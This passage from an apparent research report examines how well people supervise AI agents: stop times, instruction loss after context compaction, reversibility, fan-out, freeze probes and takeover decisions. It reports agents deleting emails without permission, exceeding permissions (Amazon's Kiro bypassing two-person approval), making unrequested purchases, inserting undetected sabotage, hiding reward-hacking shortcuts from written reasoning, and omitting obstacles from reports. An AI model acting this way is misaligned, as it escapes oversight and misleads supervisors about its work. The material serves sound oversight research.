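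The time it takes to notice the fault adds to the damage. A supervisor who notices 50 seconds after the first wrong email halts the agent at 95 seconds. By then the agent has emailed the wrong price to five customers, at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds.

Cutting the stop time to 15 seconds would reduce the number of emails sent after the supervisor notices to an average of 0.75. Limiting the agent to one email a minute would achieve the same average with the current 45-second stop time.

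### Changing the goal

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can adapt to a new instruction and keep working. They used 165 tasks on test versions of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each agent started with an incomplete or mistaken request. Around 60% of the way through, the user sent a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. The researchers counted how many tasks the agent completed as finally requested, and how many more actions it needed.

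When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. Mistral Large 3, the weakest, reached about 23%. Agents mostly adapted within the first 10 actions, so one that has not changed course by then probably won't.

Opus met the final request in 91 tasks with the message and in only 22 without it, so it clearly used the new information. It failed 73 tasks both ways, but some of these may have been too hard for it, so the figures don't mean that it ignored almost half of the messages. To find out, Zou and colleagues would have had to give the agent the complete request from the start. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, addresses the same problem by separating recovery from the basic ability to do the task.

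In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the user then changed the starting point to Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and compared the wrong journeys. Zou and colleagues note that an agent can fail this way even after acknowledging the message. Testers therefore have to check the agent's actions as well as its replies.

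Interruptions can also disrupt a model that isn't using tools. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes interrupting models partway through math and programming problems by forcing an immediate answer, asking them to hurry or changing the problem. Zou and colleagues cite it as finding severe drops in performance.

### Does the correction last?

An agent may follow an instruction at first and lose it later, as Yue's apparently did. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated her situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent had to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told to.

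The agent deleted no emails before compaction, the step that replaces a long conversation with a summary. Afterwards, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary included the instruction not to do this in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, so a reminder helps, but a supervisor can't rely on it to prevent them.

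In broader tests, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. They did much better with short conversations, keeping about 90% in one set of tasks when the conversation was a tenth of the usual length. A brief trial, like Yue's with her small inbox, will therefore overestimate how long a correction lasts. To test whether a correction lasts, researchers have to force compaction after giving it and then check the agent's later steps.

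*The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing instruction causes the failure. Five models never crossed their limits when the summary included those limits, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the user's instructions by storing them separately and adding them back after each compaction.

### Can anyone undo the damage?

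*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that developers can always remove text from an agent's context but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. *UndoBench* divides these effects into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. For example, deleting a file is reversible if the user has a copy. A mistaken payment is compensatable because the shop can refund it, though the refund may not cover a bank charge the payment caused. Sending an email is irreversible once the customer has read it.

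Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, experimented with files, databases and browsers and found that recovery depended on what had been saved beforehand and what had changed since. The same command can therefore belong to different reversibility categories at different times. They also rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale of reversibility. These ratings are tentative, because a reviewer working with AI help approved ratings for 148 tools and only 75 of them matched the originals.

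The share of effects reversed can also hide a failure to reverse the most important one. An OpenClaw agent looking for a way to move its user up a gym's waiting list removed the person in first place. Wang and colleagues report that when asked to undo this, the agent said it could not restore the person's place. Reversing everything else it did that day would not have helped the one person it harmed, who had never used the agent. Testers should therefore list irreversible effects individually.

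### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave things worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database, copying each one and then deleting the original. If the supervisor stops it after 400, neither database is complete, and a website that uses either one will be missing customers.

Munirathinam's proposed standard for stop signals therefore lets an agent take the minimum further steps needed to leave things in a safe state. This is sensible when the agent is moving records, but risky if the agent is the problem. A supervisor who sees an agent deleting the wrong database does not want it to decide what a safe state is. Supervisors need both an immediate stop and a stop at the next safe point, and testers should check what state each one leaves behind.

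Resuming work can also do harm. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, a run that resumes after an approval restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If the agent had made a payment earlier in that step, it would pay twice.

### Limits set beforehand

Limits enforced by software work even if nobody notices a fault in time. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. He had no reason to stop it until it had paid. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that could only report its findings would have given him a list instead of buying the eggs.

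They found that people typically had to choose between delegating everything and shutting the agent down, with few controls in between. Such controls could include a spending cap, an hourly limit on deletions or a delay before an action becomes final. In the email example, holding every message for two minutes would have protected all five customers, if stopping the agent also cancelled the waiting messages. Supervisors could set these limits when they review the agent's plan, since people object to plans much more often than to single actions.

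Khan built a gate that every action has to pass through and placed it outside the agent's own software. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent has no other way to act.

Limits can fail as well. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the rule. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Limits also block some legitimate work, and a limit loose enough to avoid this may allow serious damage.

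Supervisors still need a way to stop an agent, but limits on its actions can reduce the damage it does before they stop it. If the software had allowed only ten deletions an hour, Yue would still have had to run to her computer, but she would have had at most ten emails to recover.

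## How many agents can one person supervise at once?

Yue lost control of a single agent, but many people now run several at the same time. Each extra agent leaves the supervisor less attention for the others. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and they measure it with fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

### Neglect time and interaction time

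Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it performing acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine them:

**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

To measure neglect time, researchers can put a robot at a random spot, give it a random goal and time it until its performance drops below a chosen minimum. If the robot has to reach a target, its performance might be how fast it approaches the target. The result applies only to tasks of similar difficulty, because a robot gets stuck sooner where there are more obstacles.

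Suppose a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Fan-out is (12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5. The operator spends 3 minutes on the first robot and 12 on the other four, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

That schedule keeps the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the example takes 20% of the operator's time, so the operator could supervise at most three within that limit.

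Published figures for fan-out vary widely. In one simulated search task, adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *GURU* (2026) describes field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, although their measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. A fan-out figure therefore means little without a description of the task and how well the person coped.

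### Queues and lost context

The basic formula works only if the robots need help one after another. If five robots each need attention 20% of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would take up an average of between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

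The operator also has to work out what each robot was doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining this context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. It probably takes longer with more robots, because the operator has more situations to remember.

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include the time a robot spends waiting for help:

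**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If regaining context adds a minute to each intervention in the example, interaction time rises to 4 minutes and fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. If each robot also waits 2 minutes for its turn, fan-out falls to 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

They tested the extended formula on 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. They had one of four levels of computer help. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

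| Why the drone was waiting | Average waiting time |
|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed that it needed help | 263.7 s |
| The operator was working out and giving a solution | 81.5 s |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 s |

Most of the waiting therefore came from unnoticed problems rather than queues. In the busier scenario, including waiting time reduced the predicted number of agents one person could supervise by 36% to 67%. Even with the most automation, the reduction was 36%.

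One kind of help seems to have backfired. The computer warned some participants about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. In the busier scenario, these people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. But only three people used each level of help, so the differences between levels are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell intend their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can control, not as a prediction of the actual number.

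### How developers divide their attention

Software developers are probably the largest group of people who supervise several AI agents. In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their research organisation who regularly ran coding agents in parallel (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Eight said they typically had three sessions open. The most sessions a participant had ever run at once was usually between three and eight, although one described sending small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

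The developers mostly started extra sessions to fill the time while an agent was working. The figure of three therefore measures how many agents it takes to keep a developer busy, which may be more than the developer can check properly. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They sometimes returned to a session to find the agent waiting for an answer, and one developer could not remember what they had told an agent to do.

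Agents can also interfere with each other's work, which the fan-out formula ignores because it treats robots as independent. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change the same code. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one at a time would have. Extra agents may not speed up the work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding tasks in which many agents ran at once, but the steps that determined when the task was finished still happened one after another.

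The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in mid-2025 rarely monitored agents live, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning. They gave agents small tasks, checked the results and treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Some found that correcting an agent during a run was unreliable, and one had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. After each fix, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. A single intervention can therefore take several rounds, which makes interaction time hard to predict.

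In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to diagram how they supervised the agents. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned or supervised other work, and one sometimes watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussions on Reddit. Some developers wrote that a detailed plan let them leave an agent alone and manage other agents, and one described runs lasting days. Other developers complained that agents expanded the task or changed the criteria for success. The researchers chose the discussions with the most information about supervision, so the sample doesn't show how common these experiences are.

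In terms of the fan-out formula, these developers believe that a good plan lengthens neglect time. It may, but a long uninterrupted run is weak evidence of this, because an agent can keep working after it has departed from the plan. One of the developers interviewed in 2025 said that agents started doing random things after 30 minutes to an hour. Newer agents may follow the plan for longer, but developers still need a way to tell when an agent has departed from it.

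### Testing a dashboard for parallel agents

Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to make this work easier. It shows which tasks depend on each other and suggests how to divide them among agents. It also logs each session, and its dashboard flags agents that have finished, stalled, hit an error or asked a question.

In August 2026 the researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from the same company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. They had 20 minutes for each app and six tickets, or requested changes, to complete. The researchers varied which app came first and which app each developer worked on with ParallelPilot.

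| Measure | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Felt their interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

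Developers completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their peak. They said they would be comfortable supervising 4.0 agents with it in future, compared with 2.6 without it. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Nine of the 16 developers saw no difference in how easy it was to verify the agents' work, four preferred ParallelPilot for this, and three preferred working without it.

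The interviews afterwards suggest why. The dashboard showed people that an agent needed them, but not whether its approach was right or how to correct it. One participant noticed a tendency to keep moving forward instead of inspecting the work closely. Others said that tracking the sessions on their own had helped them remember what each agent was doing, and that they lost some of this knowledge when the tool did the tracking. This resembles Bainbridge's worry about displays so clear that operators learn nothing from them.

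With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in control. Ratings are also a poor guide to actual control, as the triage experiment showed. A more serious limitation is that participants did not have to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a change in the code, but they did not measure how accurately people verified the work, so the experiment can't show whether people missed more mistakes when they ran more agents. The researchers also tested the whole tool at once, so the extra speed may have come largely from better planning.

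### Can anyone know an agent's neglect time?

Neglect time was hard to measure even for simple robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found that the neglect times they measured in advance were consistently too long. In practice, people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they did not trust it. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from an instruction until the robot stops making progress or receives another instruction. This was easy to record because their simulated robots stopped when they hit an obstacle.

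An AI agent that has gone wrong may keep working, as with the fly labels that were one video frame off. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a similar problem in robots. A robot heading into a dead end can still approach its target quickly, so it appears effective even though it will have to turn back. Someone with a map can see the dead end, but the supervisor of an AI agent may have to redo part of its work to find a mistake.

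The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues mostly intervened when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. An agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing may give none of these signs until it reports that it has finished.

Using activity time for agents would therefore reward them for asking fewer questions. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes between questions, and each answer takes 3 minutes. Its fan-out appears to be (12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5. If the developer changes the agent to work for 57 minutes between questions, its fan-out appears to rise to (57 + 3) ÷ 3 = 20, even if it makes just as many mistakes as before.

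Neglect time also depends on the kind of fault. If neglect time is nine seconds, as in the PocketOS deletion, and interaction time is three minutes, fan-out is 1.05, so the supervisor would have to watch that agent constantly. An agent that can only draft text might be safe to leave for an hour. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that greater autonomy can shorten the time available to intervene while increasing how much each person has to supervise. Blocking the fastest and most harmful actions beforehand is therefore one of the few ways to raise fan-out safely.

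If nobody measures the faults supervisors miss, adding agents can look like a success. In the invented example below, each agent produces four changes an hour, 10% of them faulty. One person spends ten hours reviewing every change, and catches 75% of the faults with 5 minutes per change but only 50% with 2.5 minutes.

| | Three agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes produced | 120 | 240 |
| Review time per change | 5 min | 2.5 min |
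| Faulty changes | 12 | 24 |
| Faults caught | 9 | 12 |
| Faults missed | 3 | 12 |

Output doubles and the supervisor catches more faults than before, but the number that get through quadruples. A company that counted only completed changes would conclude that one person can supervise six agents.

A better test would add agents one at a time and, at each step, measure the catch rate and the time needed to stop a faulty agent. The person's capacity is the largest number of agents at which both remain acceptable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach for everyday use. Organisations would set a maximum review load for each person, then track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many seeded errors the reviewers find. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation would have to slow the system, pause less important agents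 or add reviewers.

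## Which of these methods carry over to fast, opaque AI agents?

Fan-out needs adjusting for AI agents because an agent can go wrong without stopping. The other older methods have similar problems. Researchers designed them for pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and robot operators, and relied on five things that were mostly true of that work:

- Researchers could list in advance the facts a person needed to know.
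- Each question about those facts had a true answer.
- The person had training for the job.
- The person watched the system continuously.
- There was a recognisable moment, such as a warning sound, when the person had to take over.

Few of these hold for someone who supervises an AI agent. A controller has the same goals every day, but an agent may get a new kind of task each time and choose a method nobody expected. Its supervisor may be a professional programmer or someone tidying a family computer, and is often doing something else while the agent works. No alarm sounds when the agent misreads its instructions. A simulator records an aircraft's altitude exactly, but there is no comparable record of why a language model chose one action over another.

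| Method | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors, with catch and false-alarm rates | Yes | Include faults spread over several steps as well as single bad commands |
| Repeated tests for lapses in attention and lost skill | Yes | Count reviews or prompts instead of minutes on watch |
| Freeze probe (SAGAT) | In part | Ask what the agent has done and will do, not why |
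| Real-time probe (SPAM) | In part | Keep the agent paused, or the right answer may change while the person looks for it |
| Takeover time | In part | Start the clock at the first faulty action instead of at a warning |
| Fan-out | In part | Measure missed faults as well as the time each agent runs unaided |
| Self-rating (SART) | Only as a measure of confidence | Ask factual questions alongside it |

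Seeded errors carry over best because the tester needs to know only which fault is in the work and whether the person found it. Nobody has to watch the agent continuously or read its reasoning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. The main weakness is that testers can plant only the faults they think of, and open-ended work allows many others.

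Every method is harder to apply when there is no trained operator. If some participants understand databases and others don't, a test comparing two displays may mostly measure that difference. Testers therefore have to recruit participants who resemble the real supervisors and report how much those participants know about the work.

Self-ratings were already a weak measure, and supervising several agents makes them harder to interpret. In the ParallelPilot experiment, developers' average rating of how clear a picture they had of overall progress rose from 3.44 to 6.06 out of 7 with the dashboard. But nobody asked them factual questions about that progress, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they knew more or only felt better informed. One participant expected to focus less on what each agent was doing and more on overall progress. A supervisor who did that could feel well informed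 while knowing less about any particular agent.

### How much faster than a reader?

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of their own everyday work with coding agents, covering 4,265 sessions by 43 developers. The median output speed was 33.9 tokens per second for Codex and 46.8 for Claude Code. Long and colleagues compare these speeds with an adult's reading speed of about 5.3 tokens per second.

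The reading speed comes from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?*, an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. Long and colleagues assume that a token is about 0.75 words, which gives:

**238 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.3 tokens per second**

While these agents are generating text, then, they produce it roughly six to nine times as fast as a person can read.

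For someone following a single agent, that ratio is too high. The agents' speed includes hidden reasoning, which the model generates before it acts and both products encrypt in their logs. In the Codex sessions, reasoning made up 41% of the output. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for tools to finish. The output in the logs averages about 19 tokens per second over the total time the agents spent on requests. If about 40% of that is hidden, as with Codex, the supervisor sees roughly 11 tokens per second, about twice reading speed.

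Even that is too fast to follow, and the true gap is probably wider. Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose, and people presumably read code and logs more slowly. To check an agent's work, a supervisor may also have to read what the agent read. The median step in the logs produced 214 tokens of output but added 875 tokens of new input, such as the results of tool calls. A person running three agents has three times as much to read.

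Hardly anyone can follow an agent's work live. Catching up afterwards is more realistic, so a test of supervision should concentrate on the moments when people review the work and make decisions. In the logs, waiting for the person took up 92% of session time, or 64% with each wait capped at an hour, but the logs don't show how much of that time people spent reading.

### A freeze probe for a coding agent

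Researchers had to build a simulator to freeze an aircraft, but the harness around an agent can pause it between steps. The answers to questions about what the agent has done are then in the log.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clean up its customer database. The agent has to merge records that share an email address and delete the spare copies, but leave alone any customer with an unpaid invoice. The tester gives the agent a copy of the database, and the supervisor sees the usual trace. At an unpredictable step, the tester pauses the agent, hides the trace and asks questions such as these:

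| Level | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many customer records has the agent deleted so far? | A comparison with the original database |
| Comprehension | Has it deleted any record it should have left alone? | A check of each deleted record against the unpaid invoices |
| Projection | Will it delete a record with an unpaid invoice in its next ten steps? | Reruns of the agent from this point |

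The tester should take the answers from the database and the command log, since the agent's own summary may leave something out. All three questions concern the agent's effects rather than its method, so they apply whether the agent edits records one at a time or writes a program that changes thousands at once. Nobody can list the relevant facts before an open-ended task begins, but the questions partly solve this problem because, for most tasks, a supervisor needs to know what has changed, whether the changes are allowed and whether anyone can undo them.

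Freezing at a randomly chosen step would waste fewer questions than freezing at a time chosen by the clock. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but those calls took up about half of the time the agents spent on requests. Around half of the freezes timed by the clock would happen while an agent was waiting for something slow, such as a long series of software tests.

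The supervisor may also be answering email when the agent pauses. They will probably do badly on all three questions, and the low score will be accurate, but it matters little if the agent can't do any harm before they come back. The tester should therefore also freeze the task at randomly chosen moments when the supervisor has to decide something, such as just before they answer an approval prompt.

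Hiding the trace raises the old objection that freeze probes test memory, which is stronger here because supervisors of agents normally look things up. The tester could ask each question again with the trace visible and time the answer, as in a real-time probe. A supervisor who can't remember how many records the agent has deleted but finds out in ten seconds is much better able to supervise than one who needs five minutes. The agent has to stay paused during the search, because a typical step takes about five seconds and a running agent could change the right answer many times in five minutes.

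### Scoring a prediction

The projection question is harder to score. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so what the agent happens to do next is only one of the things it might have done. The following method is a new suggestion and does not come from the studies above:

1. At the freeze, save the conversation, the files and the database, and record the exact versions of the model and the harness.
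2. Ask the supervisor how likely it is that the agent will delete a record with an unpaid invoice in its next ten steps.
3. Rerun the agent from the saved state 50 times, for ten steps each, in an isolated copy of the system.
4. Compare the supervisor's forecast with the share of reruns in which the deletion happened.

**Forecast error = (forecast − share of reruns)²**

Suppose the agent deletes such a record in 40 of the 50 reruns, a share of 0.8. A supervisor who said 70% has an error of (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and one who said 10% has an error of (0.1 − 0.8)² = 0.49. If the tester had looked only at the original run, there was a one in five chance that the agent would not have deleted a record in it. The two errors would then have been swapped, and the supervisor who said 10% would have appeared to be much the better forecaster.

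Fifty reruns give the true share to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish between these two supervisors' answers but not between answers of 70% and 75%. At about 11 cents per step, the average in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the reruns for one question would cost around $55.

The bigger difficulty is copying the agent's surroundings. A database is easy to copy, but if the agent writes to customers or uses a live website, the tester has to simulate the responses. The score then depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

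A score may also go out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that model updates, new tools and stored memories can change how an agent behaves from one session to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. A supervisor who could predict an agent's behavior last month may therefore do worse now.

### Questions about the agent's reasons

Supervisors often want to know why an agent did something, and a freeze probe can include such questions if someone knows the answers. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, with an AI teammate that gathered materials in the video game Minecraft while a human player built a house. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation of the AI's behaviour, a short phrase giving its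 current decision, and a diagram of the decision tree it was following. Every two minutes, the game stopped for multiple-choice questions at all three levels of situation awareness.

The explanations made no significant difference to perception, presumably because participants could already see both players' screens. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension. Only the decision tree significantly improved people's predictions of what the AI would do, compared with no explanation.

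The regular two-minute interval is a flaw because participants could prepare for each freeze. But the experiment shows that freeze probes can distinguish explanations that only help people understand what an AI is doing from those that also help them predict what it will do next.

Paleja and colleagues then had 30 people build the house with the AI. The 13 slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. The 17 faster builders took longer with explanations, possibly because reading them distracted them from building. The researchers divided the participants into these groups after seeing how fast they built, so the result needs repeating, but it is still a reason not to choose a display by probe scores alone.

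The questions about the AI's reasons had correct answers only because Paleja and colleagues had written its decision trees by hand. Each tree had just four possible outcomes and listed every fact the AI took into account. A large language model has no such tree, so the tester would have to rely on the reasoning the model writes or on its report to the user, and both can omit things that matter.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while words associated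 with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was probably taking more. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The result therefore doesn't show that written reasoning is always this incomplete. But even at the start of training, the reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine, so a tester could not have used it as an answer key.

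Reports to users can be incomplete too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they were more likely to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex.

Omissions like these are useful for testing supervisors because the tester knows about the obstacle. A tester can remove a file the agent needs, give the supervisor the agent's report, and ask the supervisor whether anything prevented the agent from finishing. The answer shows whether the supervisor checks the report against the work.

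Testers can also replace many "why" questions with "what if" questions. Instead of asking why the agent deleted a record, they can ask whether it would still have done so if the customer had an unpaid invoice, then change the invoice and rerun the agent. Paleja and colleagues asked similar questions about how their AI would act if its inputs changed. The reruns show which facts the agent's choice depends on, although not how the model arrived at it. Knowing what the choice depends on is usually enough for a supervisor to decide whether the agent can safely continue.

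### When the person and the agent agree

Some researchers want to measure the awareness of the person and the AI together. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, propose treating the AI as a team member with its own awareness. In this framework, the person and the AI each take in information, update their picture of the situation and act on it. Their pictures have to be compatible, though not necessarily identical, and each team member has to pass on what the other needs.

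Lou and colleagues also start from team awareness but doubt that it works the same way with AI agents. The theory assumes that teammates who keep updating each other will correct each other's mistakes. An agent can change its plan partway through a task, and it can produce fluent explanations with little evidence behind them. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated updates may therefore make misunderstandings worse, and that people can share an agent's picture of the situation while losing real oversight of the agent. Neither paper tests its proposals in an experiment.

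Lemkin's case supports the warning. As long as he believed his agent's mistaken answer about the rollback, the two of them would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only agreement.

To measure shared awareness, testers should ask the supervisor and the agent the same questions and score both sets of answers against the log. This can reveal mistakes they share, which might otherwise go unnoticed for a long time because no disagreement prompts the supervisor to check.

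### Noticing and catching up

Drivers who get a warning mostly steer or brake within a few seconds. Supervisors of AI agents often have to notice the problem unaided and then reconstruct the agent's work, and these two steps can take so long that reaction time hardly matters.

In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. Most of the agents had finished a request and nobody was in a hurry, so these aren't takeover times in the driving sense. But they show that a supervisor's attention can be elsewhere for a long time, and reacting two seconds faster would make no practical difference to someone who comes back after 20 minutes.

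Catching up also takes time. The average request in the logs took 4.3 minutes and produced about 4,800 tokens. If 40% of those were hidden reasoning, reading the rest would take about nine minutes, twice as long as the request took. Long and colleagues cite a higher estimate from Anthropic of about 3,200 words for a single task, which would take 13 minutes to read.

Few people would read every word, and a good summary can save a lot of time, but a supervisor who skims may miss the step that caused the problem. Short experiments probably make catching up look easier than it is. Long and colleagues note that their 20-minute sessions gave developers little time to forget what each agent was doing.

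The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police shows how long it can take to notice what an agent has done. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, though it may have discovered the tip somewhat earlier. The tip was marked as spam and probably did little harm, but the police called the delay unacceptable, according to Fortune and The Business Times. Even if someone at Anthropic had been able to halt the model within a second of learning about the tip, the police would still have received it.

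For an agent that runs unattended, timing should therefore start at the first faulty action. The tester can then record when the supervisor notices the fault, when they can correctly say what the agent has done, and when the agent stops. Because some supervisors will never notice, the share of faults noticed within a fixed time is a better measure than the average time to notice. The time limit might be a minute for an agent that edits live data and a day for one that drafts reports.

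### Deciding when to take back control

A supervisor who notices one error also has to decide whether to take over or let the agent continue. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, modeled this decision mathematically. They assume that an agent's errors cluster, because one mistake can mislead the agent in later steps. In one session they examined, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing when the step was there.

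In the model, each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. The supervisor chooses when to take control, how carefully to check the agent's work and when to hand control back. Checking makes errors less likely to spread, but both checking and handovers take time.

An invented example shows how the clustering works. Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour. Each error adds another three per hour to that rate, and the increase halves every ten minutes. If no further errors occur, the hourly error rate after a mistake is:

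**1 + 3 × (½)^(minutes since the mistake ÷ 10)**

The rate is 4 per hour immediately after the mistake, 2.5 after ten minutes and about 1.4 after half an hour. Taking over at once therefore avoids most of the extra risk. If the supervisor notices the mistake half an hour later, seven eighths of that risk has already passed, and they may take over just as the agent is becoming reliable again.

Yan and colleagues found some evidence that agents' errors cluster. They examined records from 163 coding sessions in which they had identified errors and from 950 runs of a test with conflicting goals. In both sets, earlier errors helped to predict later ones. The evidence is preliminary, partly because the coding sessions set aside for checking the predictions contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. Yan and colleagues tested their rule for taking over only in computer simulations,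 where it scored better than leaving either the person or the AI in control throughout.

Yan and colleagues assume in their model that the supervisor learns of errors promptly. They acknowledge that a delay would let errors accumulate before anyone took over and could make sustained supervision more valuable, but they don't analyze it. They also treat the human controller as costly but reliable, whereas research on automation suggests that people are less reliable when they take over after watching for a long time. Before using such a rule, a company would have to measure how long its supervisors take to notice an agent's errors and how well they work after taking control.

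## How would a full test of supervision be run?

A company can test how well its supervisors notice an agent's errors and act on them by copying two fields that already run such tests. Nuclear regulators expect real crews to handle simulated accidents in a thorough test before a plant relies on a new control room. Airports run brief, cheap tests continuously by inserting pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images that their security staff are inspecting.

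### Testing a control room

In its guidance NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how a company should test a new or modified control room. Licensed operators work through scripted events in a simulator that matches the real room, including its lighting and noise. This tests whether the equipment, procedures and people can together run the plant safely.

Much of the guidance is meant to prevent a flattering result. The testers can work for the same company as the designers, but they can't have worked on the design. The company can't choose crews for their skill, use people from earlier evaluations or train anyone on the test scenarios. It also shouldn't favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or certain to end well. Some scenarios should be tiring, and some should suddenly become busy after a quiet spell.

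The company also has to set a criterion for each measure and justify it with an engineering requirement, an existing system, a norm from many earlier systems or expert judgement. It labels each measure as pass/fail or as diagnostic; a diagnostic measure only helps to explain what happened. When interpreting the results, the company has to allow a margin of error, because real performance may vary more than performance in the test.

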